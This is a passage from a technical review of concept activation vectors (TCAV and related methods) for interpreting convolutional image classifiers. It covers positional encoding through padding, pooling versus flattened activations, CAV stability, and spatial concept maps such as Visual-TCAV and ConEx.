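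This ambiguity does no harm in Elements, because location defines the class and an accurate network must use it. It matters more for photographs. Photographers tend to put the fish in the middle, so a difference between the edge and middle CAVs for "anemone fish" could come partly from where the fish usually is. Rerunning the test on shifted or mirrored class images would help check this. If the network treats left and right alike, mirroring the images should swap the scores of the left and right CAVs.

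### Skin lesions and other published uses

To show how an analyst might use the spatial norm, Nicolson and colleagues applied it to skin cancer diagnosis, where Yan and colleagues (2023) had used CAVs. The original data are not public, so they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in a similar dataset. They then trained CAVs for twelve clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and for three features that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis (dark corners, dark borders and rulers).

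The norms for the clinical concepts were highest in the centre, as expected, because the dataset requires the lesion to be there. In earlier layers, "dark corners" had high norms in the corners. Unexpectedly, "dark borders" had high norms only along the top, so its CAV probably detected borders poorly elsewhere.

The researchers suspected that the example images were spatially unbalanced, so they retrained the CAVs with random horizontal and vertical flips. Accuracy improved, and the scores were significant in more layers. The norms hardly changed, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly, regardless of any imbalance in the example images.

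A sensible pattern of norms doesn't show that a CAV represents the concept it is labelled with. The clinical CAVs had such a pattern, but their accuracy was only 60 to 75 per cent even with the better choice of negative images. With those negatives, the CAV for regular vascular structures was closer in direction to the CAV for irregular vascular structures than to any other, although the two should have pointed in opposite directions. Their similarity was only 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, but the similarity between the CAV for regular structures and every other CAV was zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the clinical concepts could not be interpreted.

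They also reviewed earlier research that used CAVs and named eight papers that could have benefited from a check on spatial dependence. These include Yan and colleagues, Lucieri and colleagues (2020) on skin lesions, Fürböck and colleagues (2022) on breast cancer, and McGrath and colleagues (2022) on the chess program AlphaZero. Authors who had checked any of the study's three properties had done so only by training CAVs in several layers. This doesn't show that the published results are wrong. The concern about uneven weights doesn't apply in the same form to papers that pooled their activations first, although the channels can still encode location.

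### Why convolutional networks encode position

If a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, an object should produce the same channel values wherever it appears, and only the position of those values in the grid should reveal its location. A flattened CAV can encode location from that spatial order alone. But a ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its final layer, which discards the order, so it could learn "striped triangles on the left" only if the channel values also contained the location.

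They do, as Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found when they tested commonly used networks. The main source is padding. A filter three cells wide that is centred on the first cell of a row hangs over the edge, and most networks fill the missing cell with a zero. Suppose the filter has three weights of 1 and the input is a row of six ones. The output is

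2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2,

and a second layer with the same filter gives

5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5.

The input was the same everywhere, but the output depends on the distance from the border, and this effect reaches one cell further in with each layer.

Other filters can produce different values on the left and right. A filter that copies the value to the left of each position turns the six ones into 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. After three such layers the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so the channel is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. A later layer can subtract this channel from a stripe channel and set negative results to zero, as most networks do after a convolution. The result is a channel for stripes on the left. Its average over the whole map is positive only if there are stripes in the left half, so the pooled value still contains information about location.

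Experiments support the mechanism illustrated by the toy row. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that zero padding leads networks to encode position and that networks without padding do not. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains the last step, in which position passes through a global pooling layer because the order of the channels encodes it.

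The type of padding also affects positional bias. *AdaSpot* (2026), a method for finding the exact moment of events in sports videos, uses saliency maps to choose which part of each frame to examine closely. With zero padding, the chosen regions drifted towards the centre of the frame, which the paper attributes to weaker activations near the borders, as in the row of numbers above. The bias did not appear in any experiment with replicate padding, which repeats the outermost values instead of adding zeros.

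Padding gives a network information about position, and the training data influence whether the network uses it. Nicolson and colleagues cite Biscione and Bowers (2021), who found that convolutional networks are not inherently invariant to translation but can learn to be, given suitable data. The location classes in Elements instead encourage a network to use position, since a network that ignored location would get them wrong.

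### Position in later concept vectors

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that separate weights for each position require more training pictures and make it easier for a classifier to learn something other than the concept. They did not repeat the experiments with left and right probe sets, but they tested this concern by also training pooled CAVs for comparison.

CAVs trained on activations summed over positions had 49 times fewer weights than flattened CAVs and were slightly more accurate, at 84.8 per cent against 82.9. They also responded less to mirroring the picture, scoring 0.995 against 0.989 on a scale where 1 means that mirroring has no effect along the CAV. The smaller response is partly true by construction, because mirroring mostly rearranges the positions, which doesn't change a sum over them.

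Accuracy is a poor guide to what a CAV represents, so the small gap in accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much position matters. Another experiment began with a classifier trained for a concept such as "horse". Horseless pictures that it wrongly accepted then became the positive examples for a second classifier. Classifiers trained this way still identified the real concepts with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. A classifier that relies on location could also score well if the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures.

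The researchers found this kind of bias for some concepts. When they mapped which parts of an image contributed to the match with "building", the CAVs often highlighted the upper corners. The researchers suspect that the corners help to tell whether an image was taken outdoors, perhaps by showing whether there is sky. But sky detection alone would not explain why the CAVs responded to the corners rather than the whole sky.

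The effect was much weaker in the pooled CAVs but did not disappear, so the activations in the corners must themselves be different. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore suspect padding, citing Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), who showed that convolutional layers can exploit absolute location. They did not test this by changing the padding, and they leave open to what extent ResNet-50 represents features at fixed positions in the image.

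## Averaging over positions: vector length, stability and what is lost

A flattened CAV for the last feature map of ResNet-50 has 100,352 weights, which are usually learned from about 100 images. Pooling reduces the number of weights to 2,048, which makes the CAV easier to estimate, but it discards information about where a feature was and, depending on the type of pooling, how strong or widespread it was.

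### More weights than pictures

Suppose the analyst labels each of the 100 pictures +1 or −1. A CAV v separates them perfectly if a · v equals the label for every picture. This gives 100 equations with 100,352 unknowns. They have a solution as long as no picture's activations are a weighted sum of the others', which is almost certain with so many dimensions. A classifier could therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures even if the analyst shuffled the labels, so the analyst can't tell from training accuracy whether the network represents the concept.

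The equations also have many solutions. Adding to v any vector at right angles to all 100 activation vectors leaves the results on the training pictures unchanged, and there are 100,252 independent directions of this kind. The fitting procedure determines which solution is used. TCAV usually uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which penalizes large weights, so its CAV is a weighted sum of the training pictures' activation vectors. Each piece vᵢⱼ therefore depends on what those pictures happened to show at that position.

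Pictures with a non-zero weight in this sum are called support vectors. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, counted them for 40 concepts in the last ResNet-50 map, using 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones for each concept. On average, 77 per cent of the concept pictures and 98 per cent of the random ones were support vectors, so most of the pictures helped to determine the CAV.

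Training accuracy remains uninformative after pooling. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 2,049 points in general position, whatever their labels, and 100 pictures give only 100 points. Treating each of a picture's 49 positions as an example gives 4,900 points, too many for this guarantee, but positions in the same picture are not independent. If any two of them had a correlation of 0.3, the 49 positions would estimate a channel's average only as precisely as 49/(1 + 48 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2 independent values, and all 4,900 points only as precisely as about 320. An analyst who tests such a classifier should hold back whole pictures, because positions from a training picture would make the test too easy.

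Accuracy on held-out pictures is a better check. A CAV trained to separate two random sets should get only about half of new pictures right, even if it was perfect on the training pictures. TCAV's significance test adds a second check by using random CAVs to test whether the class responds more consistently to the concept's direction than to an arbitrary one.

CAVs for the same concept can classify held-out pictures accurately and still point in very different directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained CAVs on 60 pictures per concept from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, and tested them on other pictures. In the last ResNet-50 map, the SVM-based CAVs were 98 per cent accurate, but those trained for the same concept against different random pictures had an average similarity in direction of 0.19, which means they were nearly at right angles. These CAVs are almost interchangeable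 as detectors, but their dot products with the gradient, and so their TCAV scores, can differ.

### Replacing the classifier with an average

FastCAV, the method proposed by Schmalwasser and colleagues, doesn't train a classifier. It averages the activations of all concept and random pictures, and takes the direction from this overall average to the average of the concept pictures. If μ_c and μ_r are the averages of n_c concept pictures and n_r random ones, the result is

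μ_c − (n_c μ_c + n_r μ_r)/(n_c + n_r) = n_r/(n_c + n_r) × (μ_c − μ_r).

The fraction affects only the length, which FastCAV rescales to 1. FastCAV therefore gives the same direction as the difference of means.

FastCAV uses flattened activations. It reports the full 100,352 dimensions for the last ResNet-50 map, and its average of 341,197 dimensions over five ResNet-50 layers also matches complete maps. In the 2 by 2 example, FastCAV's vector would be tied to the left column, like any other flattened difference of means.

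Computing a CAV for the last ResNet-50 map took 0.3 seconds with FastCAV and 13.8 seconds with an SVM. The reported speed-up is 46.4 times on average and 63.6 times at most. For both methods, computing time grows in proportion to vector length. Pooling the last ResNet-50 map shortens the vector 49-fold, so it could save about as much time as replacing the SVM with FastCAV.

FastCAV was as accurate as the SVM in this layer and much more stable. With different random pictures, its CAVs had an average similarity to one another of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the SVM-based CAVs. The average similarity between a FastCAV and an SVM-based CAV was 0.78. The two methods must have used the same random pictures, because the SVM-based CAVs vary so much that this average could otherwise be at most √0.19 × √0.82 ≈ 0.40. Changing the random pictures therefore affected the SVM's direction more than replacing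 the SVM with FastCAV did.

In theory, the two directions are identical if the activations in both sets are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction and every image is a support vector. Flattened maps don't have the same spread in every direction because neighbouring positions are correlated, so it is not surprising that the measured similarity is below 1.

The TCAV scores also broadly agreed. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", particularly in later layers, and FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs. But a stable CAV isn't necessarily accurate. In a test on chest X-rays, the average similarity between runs was 0.79 for FastCAV and 0.46 for an SVM, but their accuracies were only 72 and 71 per cent, respectively.

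### How many random pictures are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, calculated how much a CAV changes when the concept pictures stay the same and the analyst draws a new set of N random ones. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries. For the difference of means, the result follows directly. The concept average is constant and the average of N independent pictures has 1/N of the variance of one picture, so

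variability = (total variance of the random pictures' activations) / N.

Doubling N halves the variability. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that this 1/N rule also holds for trained classifiers when N is large, under some technical conditions. They tested it with N between 10 and 300 on several image classifiers and on models for tabular data and text. For each classifier, they fitted a curve a/N + b, where b is the variability that would remain however many random pictures the analyst used. The values below follow from their curves for a middle layer of ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

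| Way of computing the CAV | Fitted curve | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe all three as falling at a rate of roughly 1/N. That fits the difference of means well, but the SVM's variability falls by little more than a third when N grows thirtyfold. This slow decline matters because the original TCAV code uses an SVM by default. One possible cause is randomness in training, which Schmalwasser and colleagues also blame for the variation in their SVM-based CAVs. More pictures would not necessarily remove that randomness.

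The directional derivative is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. Like Schnoor and colleagues, Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to derivatives so close to zero that tiny errors in the CAV flip their sign. The remaining variation was small in the ResNet-50 layer above, where the fitted curve for logistic regression levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the score.

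Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s. If the variance of a single run levels off at 100 random pictures, splitting 2,000 pictures into 20 runs of 100 gives a mean score with a twentieth of the variance of one run with all 2,000. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for TCAV scores. For uses that depend on the direction itself, such as removing a bias from a network, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as computing resources allow.

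They don't say in their account of the experiments how they turned activation maps into vectors. Flattening is more likely, because it is usual in TCAV software.

The 1/N rule applies to both flattened and pooled vectors, but their variability at a given N can differ. A simplified model gives a rough estimate of this difference for CAVs computed as a difference of means. Suppose a concept changes the activations by w wherever it appears, the random pictures' activations have the same variance at all 49 positions, and any two positions have a correlation of 0.3. Pooling also shortens the CAV, so a fair comparison divides the variability by the CAV's squared length. The table gives this ratio relative to that of a flattened CAV for a concept that fills the whole map.

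| Where the concept appears | Flattened CAV | Pooled CAV |
|---|---|---|
| At all 49 positions | 1 | 0.31 |
| At one position, equally often at each | 2,401 | 755 |
| At one position, always the same | 49 | 755 |

In the first two rows, pooling reduces the relative variability by about two thirds, as much as tripling the number of random pictures would. In the last row, it makes the CAV about 15 times more variable because it mixes the one relevant position with 48 irrelevant ones. Pooling therefore tends to make CAVs more stable, except when the concept is small and always appears in the same place, such as a logo in one corner.

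### Using the pooled layer in place of earlier ones

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing the TCAV score only at the output of global average pooling and using it to estimate the scores for the last few layers before pooling. Each CAV there scores exactly 0 or 1, as in the last convolutional map. A single dot product between the CAV and the class's output weights determines the score, so no images of the class are needed. On ResNet-50, this cut running time by 13 to 32 per cent.

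To test the estimate, they measured the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts, so 1 means identical scores. The table shows the agreement between the pooled layer and the five blocks before it in ResNet-50. For skin lesions, the concepts were clinical features such as irregular streaks. For ImageNet, the concept was "stripes", tested on animal classes such as zebra, lion and tiger.

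| Blocks before pooling | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, SVM | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (last map) | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

When CAVs are computed as a difference of means, the pooled CAV is the average of the flattened CAV's pieces, and only that average affects the score in the last map. The scores must therefore be equal if both CAVs come from the same pictures, so the perfect agreement in the first row is not evidence that the network represents concepts similarly in both layers.

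The lower rows are more informative. For skin lesions, the pooled layer was a good proxy for all five blocks when Aslam and colleagues used the difference of means. For ImageNet, agreement fell to 0.244 five blocks back, so the two layers often gave opposite answers about stripes. The SVM did better there, and the researchers recommend it for ImageNet because they suspect that the difference of means finds a worse direction in such a complex task. The comparison can't show which layer's score is more accurate, because there is no ground truth to check either against.

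Aslam and colleagues' results for Inception-v3 also show how pooling can stabilize a score. For the concept "necktie" and the class "non-blonde hair", 30 SVM-based CAVs from the last convolutional map had a mean score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Those are the values that 16 ones and 14 zeros would give, so a CAV was about as likely to score 0 as 1. At the pooled layer, all 30 CAVs scored 1. The paper doesn't specify how the earlier maps were turned into vectors, but this contrast suggests that they were flattened. If the last map had been averaged over positions, the SVM would have received the same vectors at both layers.

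The effect was much smaller in ResNet-50, where 29 of the 30 CAVs from the last map scored 1, for a mean of 0.967. Computing CAVs as a difference of means gave a score of 1 in every run in both networks, with or without pooling. It also reduced the variation between runs across most of the networks and datasets. In ResNet-50, for example, it lowered the average standard deviation for skin lesions from 0.268 to 0.111. An analyst can therefore keep flattened vectors and gain some stability by computing CAVs this way.

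### What averages and maxima keep

Besides reducing the number of weights, pooling can deliberately discard position. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, which groups similar images instead of training CAVs, treats position as a distraction because where an animal appears in an image doesn't change what it is. It also mentions that pooling requires less computation.

The choice between average and maximum determines what else pooling discards. If a feature appears at only one of the 49 positions, averaging divides its activation by 49. The maximum keeps the full value, but that value would be the same if the feature appeared at all 49. The table compares three patterns in one channel.

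| Activations in the channel | Average | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 at every position | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9.8 at every position | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |

A strong, local feature can have the same average as a weak, widespread one and the same maximum as a strong, widespread one. *Neural Activation Patterns* suggests combining the average with the standard deviation, which separates all three cases. This doubles the length of the vector, to 4,096 numbers for the last ResNet-50 map. Combining the minimum and maximum is less useful in the many layers that set negative activations to zero, because the minimum is then often zero.

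How much the dilution matters depends on the variation in the rest of the picture. Suppose a channel's values vary randomly and independently at each position, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A feature that adds 5 at one position raises the picture's average by only 0.10, which is easy to miss because the average already varies by about 0.14 from picture to picture. The same feature clearly raises the maximum, from about 2.2 to about 5. A feature that adds 0.5 at every position raises both the average and the maximum by 0.5. This is more than three times the usual variation in the average, but only about as much as the maximum normally varies. Maxima are therefore better suited to small, distinct features such as a logo, and averages to textures that cover much of the picture.

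Maximum pooling, however, complicates the TCAV score. A step along a CAV learned from averages corresponds to the same step at every position of the map. With maxima, there is no such fixed correspondence, because a small change in a channel's maximum is a change at the position where that channel peaks, and that position can vary between channels and pictures. If an analyst applies the CAV at every position anyway, the score measures the effect of a direction learned from peaks on positions that mostly aren't peaks.

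Averages, maxima and standard deviations discard information about which features occur at the same position. Suppose a map has two positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for triangles. A striped triangle next to an empty background gives the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0). A striped square next to a plain triangle gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both pictures, each channel has an average of 0.5, a maximum of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A pooled CAV therefore can't distinguish the two pictures unless the network has a separate channel for striped triangles. In the unpooled map, the pair (1, 1) at a single position identifies the striped triangle.

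## Testing a concept separately at each position

An analyst can keep the positions separate by learning one channel vector and applying it at each position. Wang and Lee call such a vector a Spatial Activation Concept Vector (SACV).

### From guidance images to two maps

The method starts with pictures of the concept and pictures of other things, which Wang and Lee call guidance images. In a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, each picture's activation map splits into 196 vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector gets its picture's label, so 30 striped pictures provide 5,880 positive examples. A linear classifier learns to separate these from the other pictures' vectors, and its 512 weights form the SACV v.

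For a new image, the analyst computes two maps. If aᵢⱼ holds the activations at position (i, j) and gᵢⱼ the gradient of the class score there, then

presence at (i, j) = aᵢⱼ · v, and contribution at (i, j) = gᵢⱼ · v.

The presence map shows how strongly the activations at each position match the concept, and it is the same for every class. The contribution map depends on the class, because it gives, for each position, the rate at which the class score would change if only the activations there moved along v.

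A position can have a high contribution even if the concept is absent there. For example, suppose v = (1, 0), a zebra's flank has activations (5, 1) and gradient (0.1, 0), and a patch of grass has activations (0, 1) and gradient (0.6, 0). The flank has a presence of 5 and a contribution of 0.1, while the grass has a presence of 0 and a contribution of 0.6. This can happen if the network has already detected enough stripes on the flank that more of them there would barely raise the score. An analyst who read the contribution map as a map of the evidence for "zebra" would wrongly pick the grass over the flank.

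In the last map of ResNet-50, where the gradient is the same everywhere, the contribution map is uniform, but the presence map still varies.

Wang and Lee tested the method on VGG19, which has several layers after its last map, using striped pictures from a texture collection. The presence map peaked at 5.64, 6.61, 8.11 and 9.10 in four zebra images, and at 2.07, 3.80, 3.83 and 3.94 in pictures of hay, a boat, an elephant and a butterfly. The zebras stood out in later layers but not in an early one, and the contribution to the class "zebra" was highest on the animals.

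These eight pictures are the only numerical evidence in the two-page paper. It has no benchmark and no comparison with vectors for random concepts. The pictures with high values all show zebras, so a vector for "zebra" could have passed the same test as one for "striped". The maps also omit the classifier's offset b. The classifier counts a position as striped if aᵢⱼ · v + b is positive, so readers can't tell from the value 3.94 alone whether the classifier found stripes on the butterfly.

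Handling positions individually keeps background terms out of the sum that contains the object's terms. The background can still affect the activations at a position, which depend on a wide receptive field, and the gradient there, which depends on the whole image. Wang and Lee's argument that this method removes interference from the background is therefore only partly right.

### When the background inherits the label

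The method assumes that every position in a guidance image shows the concept. This is reasonable for a close-up of striped fabric, but in a photo of a dog on a lawn, it also labels the positions that show grass as "dog".

Suppose a dog covers 10 of the 49 positions in each dog picture and grass covers the rest. One channel is 1 at dog positions and 0 elsewhere, another is 1 at grass positions and 0 elsewhere, and the random pictures contain grass at a tenth of their positions and no dogs. The average over all positions is (0.20, 0.80) for the dog pictures and (0, 0.10) for the random ones, so the difference of means is (0.20, 0.70). The dot product of this vector with the activation is 0.70 at a grass position and only 0.20 at a dog position.

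Training on inherited labels also favours a classifier that accepts grass along with dogs. With equally many positive and negative positions, a perfect dog detector would match only 60 per cent of the labels, because it would reject all the grass in the dog pictures. A classifier that accepted both dogs and grass would match 95 per cent. High accuracy on inherited labels can therefore indicate that a classifier is detecting the background as well as the concept.

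The result improves if the negatives are lawns without dogs. Their average is then (0, 1), and the difference becomes (0.20, −0.20), which is positive on the dog and negative on the grass. De Santis and colleagues chose negatives this way for a network trained on celebrity photos, comparing faces with a beard or lipstick to faces without.

In deep layers, the label a position inherits from its image can be partly accurate even when the position lies outside the object. A position on the grass next to a dog has a receptive field that includes the dog, so its activations may encode the dog. But training on such positions also makes the vector respond outside the dog's outline.

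### Learning from masks

A more direct solution is to label the positions themselves. This requires a mask for each picture, marking the concept's pixels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned channel vectors for 682 concepts this way, using the Broden dataset.

Net2Vec first converted each channel into a binary signal, equal to 1 only where the activation was among the channel's highest 0.5 per cent across the dataset. It then learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum reproduced the concept's segmentation mask, with a correction for the small area that most concepts cover. All the training images contained the concept, so the negative examples came from their backgrounds. Because the weights apply to binary signals, they don't directly define the direction in the original activations that a contribution map requires.

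For comparison, Fong and Vedaldi also learned vectors from averaged activations and image labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the mask-based vector for "dog" was most similar to the one for "cat" (0.81), followed by "horse" and "muzzle" (both 0.73). The "dog" vector learned from averages was closest to "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), with no other animal in the top five. This is probably because dogs and cats look alike at a single position, whereas an average over the picture mainly reflects what occurs together with a dog. The two procedures also used different negative examples, and only one used yes-or-no signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

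Mask-based vectors are limited by the resolution of the activation map. Fong and Vedaldi's method did poorly on objects that covered less than 1 per cent of the image, especially in later layers. In a 7 by 7 map, one position covers about 2 per cent of the image. GoogLeNet's last map is this size and gave worse masks than VGG16's 14 by 14 map, but an earlier 14 by 14 GoogLeNet layer did better than VGG16.

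Even with perfect masks, one vector may not be enough to represent a concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) learned a separate channel vector for each picture. They adjusted its weights until the weighted sum of the picture's channels, enlarged to 100 by 100 cells, matched the picture's mask. When they grouped the vectors, those for "car" formed clusters for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars, and some overlapped with the vectors for "truck" and "bus". A single vector averages over such variants, so a presence map made with it could miss distant cars even though the network represents them.

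A vector learned from one picture separates the concept only from that picture's background. If the picture shows a cat on a sofa, the vector separates that cat from that sofa. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore don't expect it to work well on other pictures. They also don't expect the average of many such vectors to equal the vector learned from all the pictures together. They treat this sensitivity as useful for finding unusual combinations of object and background, but it is a drawback for a presence map that an analyst can compare across images.

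### Pooling first, then applying the vector at each position

Visual-TCAV needs no masks. De Santis and colleagues compare its pooled difference of means with the activation at every position of a new image and set negative matches to zero. This gives a concept map showing where the network detects the concept.

This doesn't solve the problem of inherited labels. The pooled vector equals the one from inherited labels, so Visual-TCAV would also have obtained (0.20, 0.70) for the dogs on lawns. An analyst could at least notice the error from a concept map, because the map would highlight the lawn.

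Visual-TCAV puts raw presence maps on a fixed scale. It summarizes each example picture's map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 this is 10/4 = 2.5, much closer to the maximum of 3 than to the average of 1. The top of the scale is the median of these means over the concept pictures, and the bottom is the median over the negative pictures. Visual-TCAV then clips map values to this range and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.

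Scaling each map to its own minimum and maximum would make the concept seem present in every picture. De Santis and colleagues measured this effect with their network trained entirely on tagged pictures. On test pictures without the "C" tag, the "C" map averaged 0.44 with separate scaling and 0.003 with the fixed scale.

Visual-TCAV also replaces the gradient with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient between all-zero activations and the actual ones, then multiplies it by the activations. The result estimates how much each activation contributed to the class score. Visual-TCAV keeps the positive contributions, weights the channels by the positive entries of the concept vector, multiplies the result at each position by the concept map and adds up the positions. In the earlier example, the grass would get 0 because it has no stripes. For an ox that a network misclassified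 as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

To check these attributions, they removed the concept from the last layer's activations by subtracting, at each position, any amount along the concept vector above the average in the negative pictures. If the attributions are right, removing the concept with the highest attribution should lower the class score most. Over 49 pairs of concepts and classes, the order of the effects matched the order of the attributions perfectly in three networks and with a rank correlation of 0.75 in the fourth. There were at most three concepts per class, which makes a perfect match less impressive. The experiment also removes the same vector that produced the attribution, so it supports the claim that this direction matters to the class but can't show that the direction means "spotted".

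*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines pooling with automatically generated masks. A language model proposes features for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. For each concept, ConEx uses 100 outlined segments as positive examples and 100 segments of other concepts as negatives. It passes them through the network, keeping only activations from inside the outlines, then takes the difference between the positive and negative means and averages it over positions. The lawn around a dog is therefore labelled "dog" only if the segmentation model draws the outline badly.

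ConEx applies this channel vector at each position of a new image and sets negative scores to zero. It then divides the scores by a reference value and caps them at 1. To get the reference value, it averages the positive examples' activation maps, applies the vector at each position of the average map and takes the highest score.

This step can make the result depend again on where the segments were in the examples. Suppose each positive segment covers one of 49 positions, with a match of 1. The channel vector is the same whether the segments all cover the same position or are spread evenly, but the average map differs. If they all cover the same position, the highest value in the map is 1. If they are spread evenly, every value is 1/49, so any match above about 0.02 reaches the cap, and weak and strong detections look the same.

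To measure a concept's importance as well as its presence, ConEx multiplies the normalized map by relevance values from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces the class score back through the network and assigns each activation a share of it. Elisha and colleagues then add up the maps of all concepts for a class, weighting each concept by how much the class probability falls when they blank out its region.

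The ConEx paper tested the combined map by revealing an image's pixels in order of importance, which should raise the class probability quickly, and by deleting them in that order, which should lower it. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.11 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.49 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 58.03 and 9.53 for the strongest saliency method. In a study with 58 people, participants could choose up to three of five candidate explanations for a highlighted concept. They matched the concept to the right explanation 72 per cent of the time for ConEx and 58 per cent for ACE.

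The insertion and deletion scores test the sum of all concepts, so they don't show that any single concept map is correct. Elisha and colleagues also ran a more relevant experiment, in which they kept the rest of ConEx but built the vectors as Visual-TCAV does. Insertion fell from 59.21 to 56.98 and deletion rose from 8.34 to 10.61. In another comparison, vectors learned from segments had an average similarity of 0.68 to new examples of their concept, against 0.59 for vectors learned from full images. The new examples were also segments, which favours the vectors learned from segments. The two results suggest that keeping the background out improves the vectors, but they don't show by how much on ordinary photographs.

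### From a map back to one score

A contribution map describes one image. To decide whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the analyst has to reduce each map to one number and combine the numbers across many images. Wang and Lee don't propose a way to do this, and the obvious methods can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a zebra image has four positions, with the animal at the first and grass at the other three. More stripes on the animal would raise the zebra score by 3, but stripes in the grass would lower it, perhaps because they look like a fence. More grass on the animal would lower the score slightly, and more grass elsewhere would raise it slightly. The last column adds up only the contributions at positions where the concept is present.

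| Concept | Contributions | Sum | Maximum | Share of positive positions | Sum where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3, −1, −1, −2 | −1 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Grass | −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Grass supports the class and stripes mostly count against it when measured by the sum or the share of positions. However, stripes matter more than grass when measured by the maximum, or by the sum over positions where the concept is present. If 100 zebra images all looked like this, a TCAV score based on the sign of the sum would be 0 for stripes and 1 for grass.

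Summing the contributions over positions gives the sensitivity that TCAV would compute for a CAV with v at every position, but it loses the separation of object and background that motivated the method. The share of positions doesn't account for the size of the contributions, so a large background can outweigh a small object even if the object's contributions are larger.

The maximum has a different weakness, which is a bias towards positive values. If the contributions at 49 positions had random and independent signs, at least one would almost certainly be positive, so nearly every image would count in favour of the concept, whatever the concept was. Real positions are correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A score of 0.5 is therefore no longer neutral, and the analyst needs scores from random vectors as a baseline.

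Counting only the positions where the concept is present best fits the question "did the stripes in this image support the class?" *CAVLI* (Shukla, 2023) similarly treats a decision as dependent on a concept if the regions associated with the concept overlap those that were useful for the decision. Visual-TCAV and ConEx both multiply presence by relevance at each position, sum the products and average over images.

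These methods can miss cases where the absence of a concept is evidence for a class. The network that De Santis and colleagues trained only on tagged pictures labelled an image "zebra" whenever it contained neither the "T" nor the "C" tag. In such an image, both tags have zero presence and zero attribution, although their absence decides the class. A contribution map could show this through negative values for "T", since adding the tag would lower the zebra score.

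Published scores show how much two methods can differ on real photographs. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* lists scores for 41 concepts, averaged over two layers in each of four networks. The table shows the scores for the class "waffle iron", with the standard deviation after each average.

| Concept | TCAV | Visual-TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.805 ± 0.176 | 0.019 ± 0.013 |
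| Cast iron | 0.740 ± 0.231 | 0.130 ± 0.081 |
| Waffled | 0.705 ± 0.269 | 0.098 ± 0.059 |
| Metal | 0.690 ± 0.300 | 0.052 ± 0.034 |

"Kitchen" ranks first by TCAV and last by Visual-TCAV. The TCAV scores are too close together, given their spread, for their order to mean much. Visual-TCAV separates "kitchen" from "cast iron" more clearly. But it also uses a different vector and measures magnitudes instead of signs, so we can't attribute the reversal to the treatment of positions alone.

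## How ACE represents image segments

ACE, the method by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds its own concepts, unlike TCAV and Visual-TCAV. It cuts the images of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network as if it were a whole image, and groups segments with similar activations. Each segment loses its position in the original image before the network computes an activation map, so flattening the map has a different effect than in TCAV.

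### From 50 pictures to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 50 training pictures of each. The SLIC algorithm divided each picture into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It did this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the larger segments could capture objects and the smaller ones parts or textures. This produced about 145 overlapping segments per picture and 7,250 per class.

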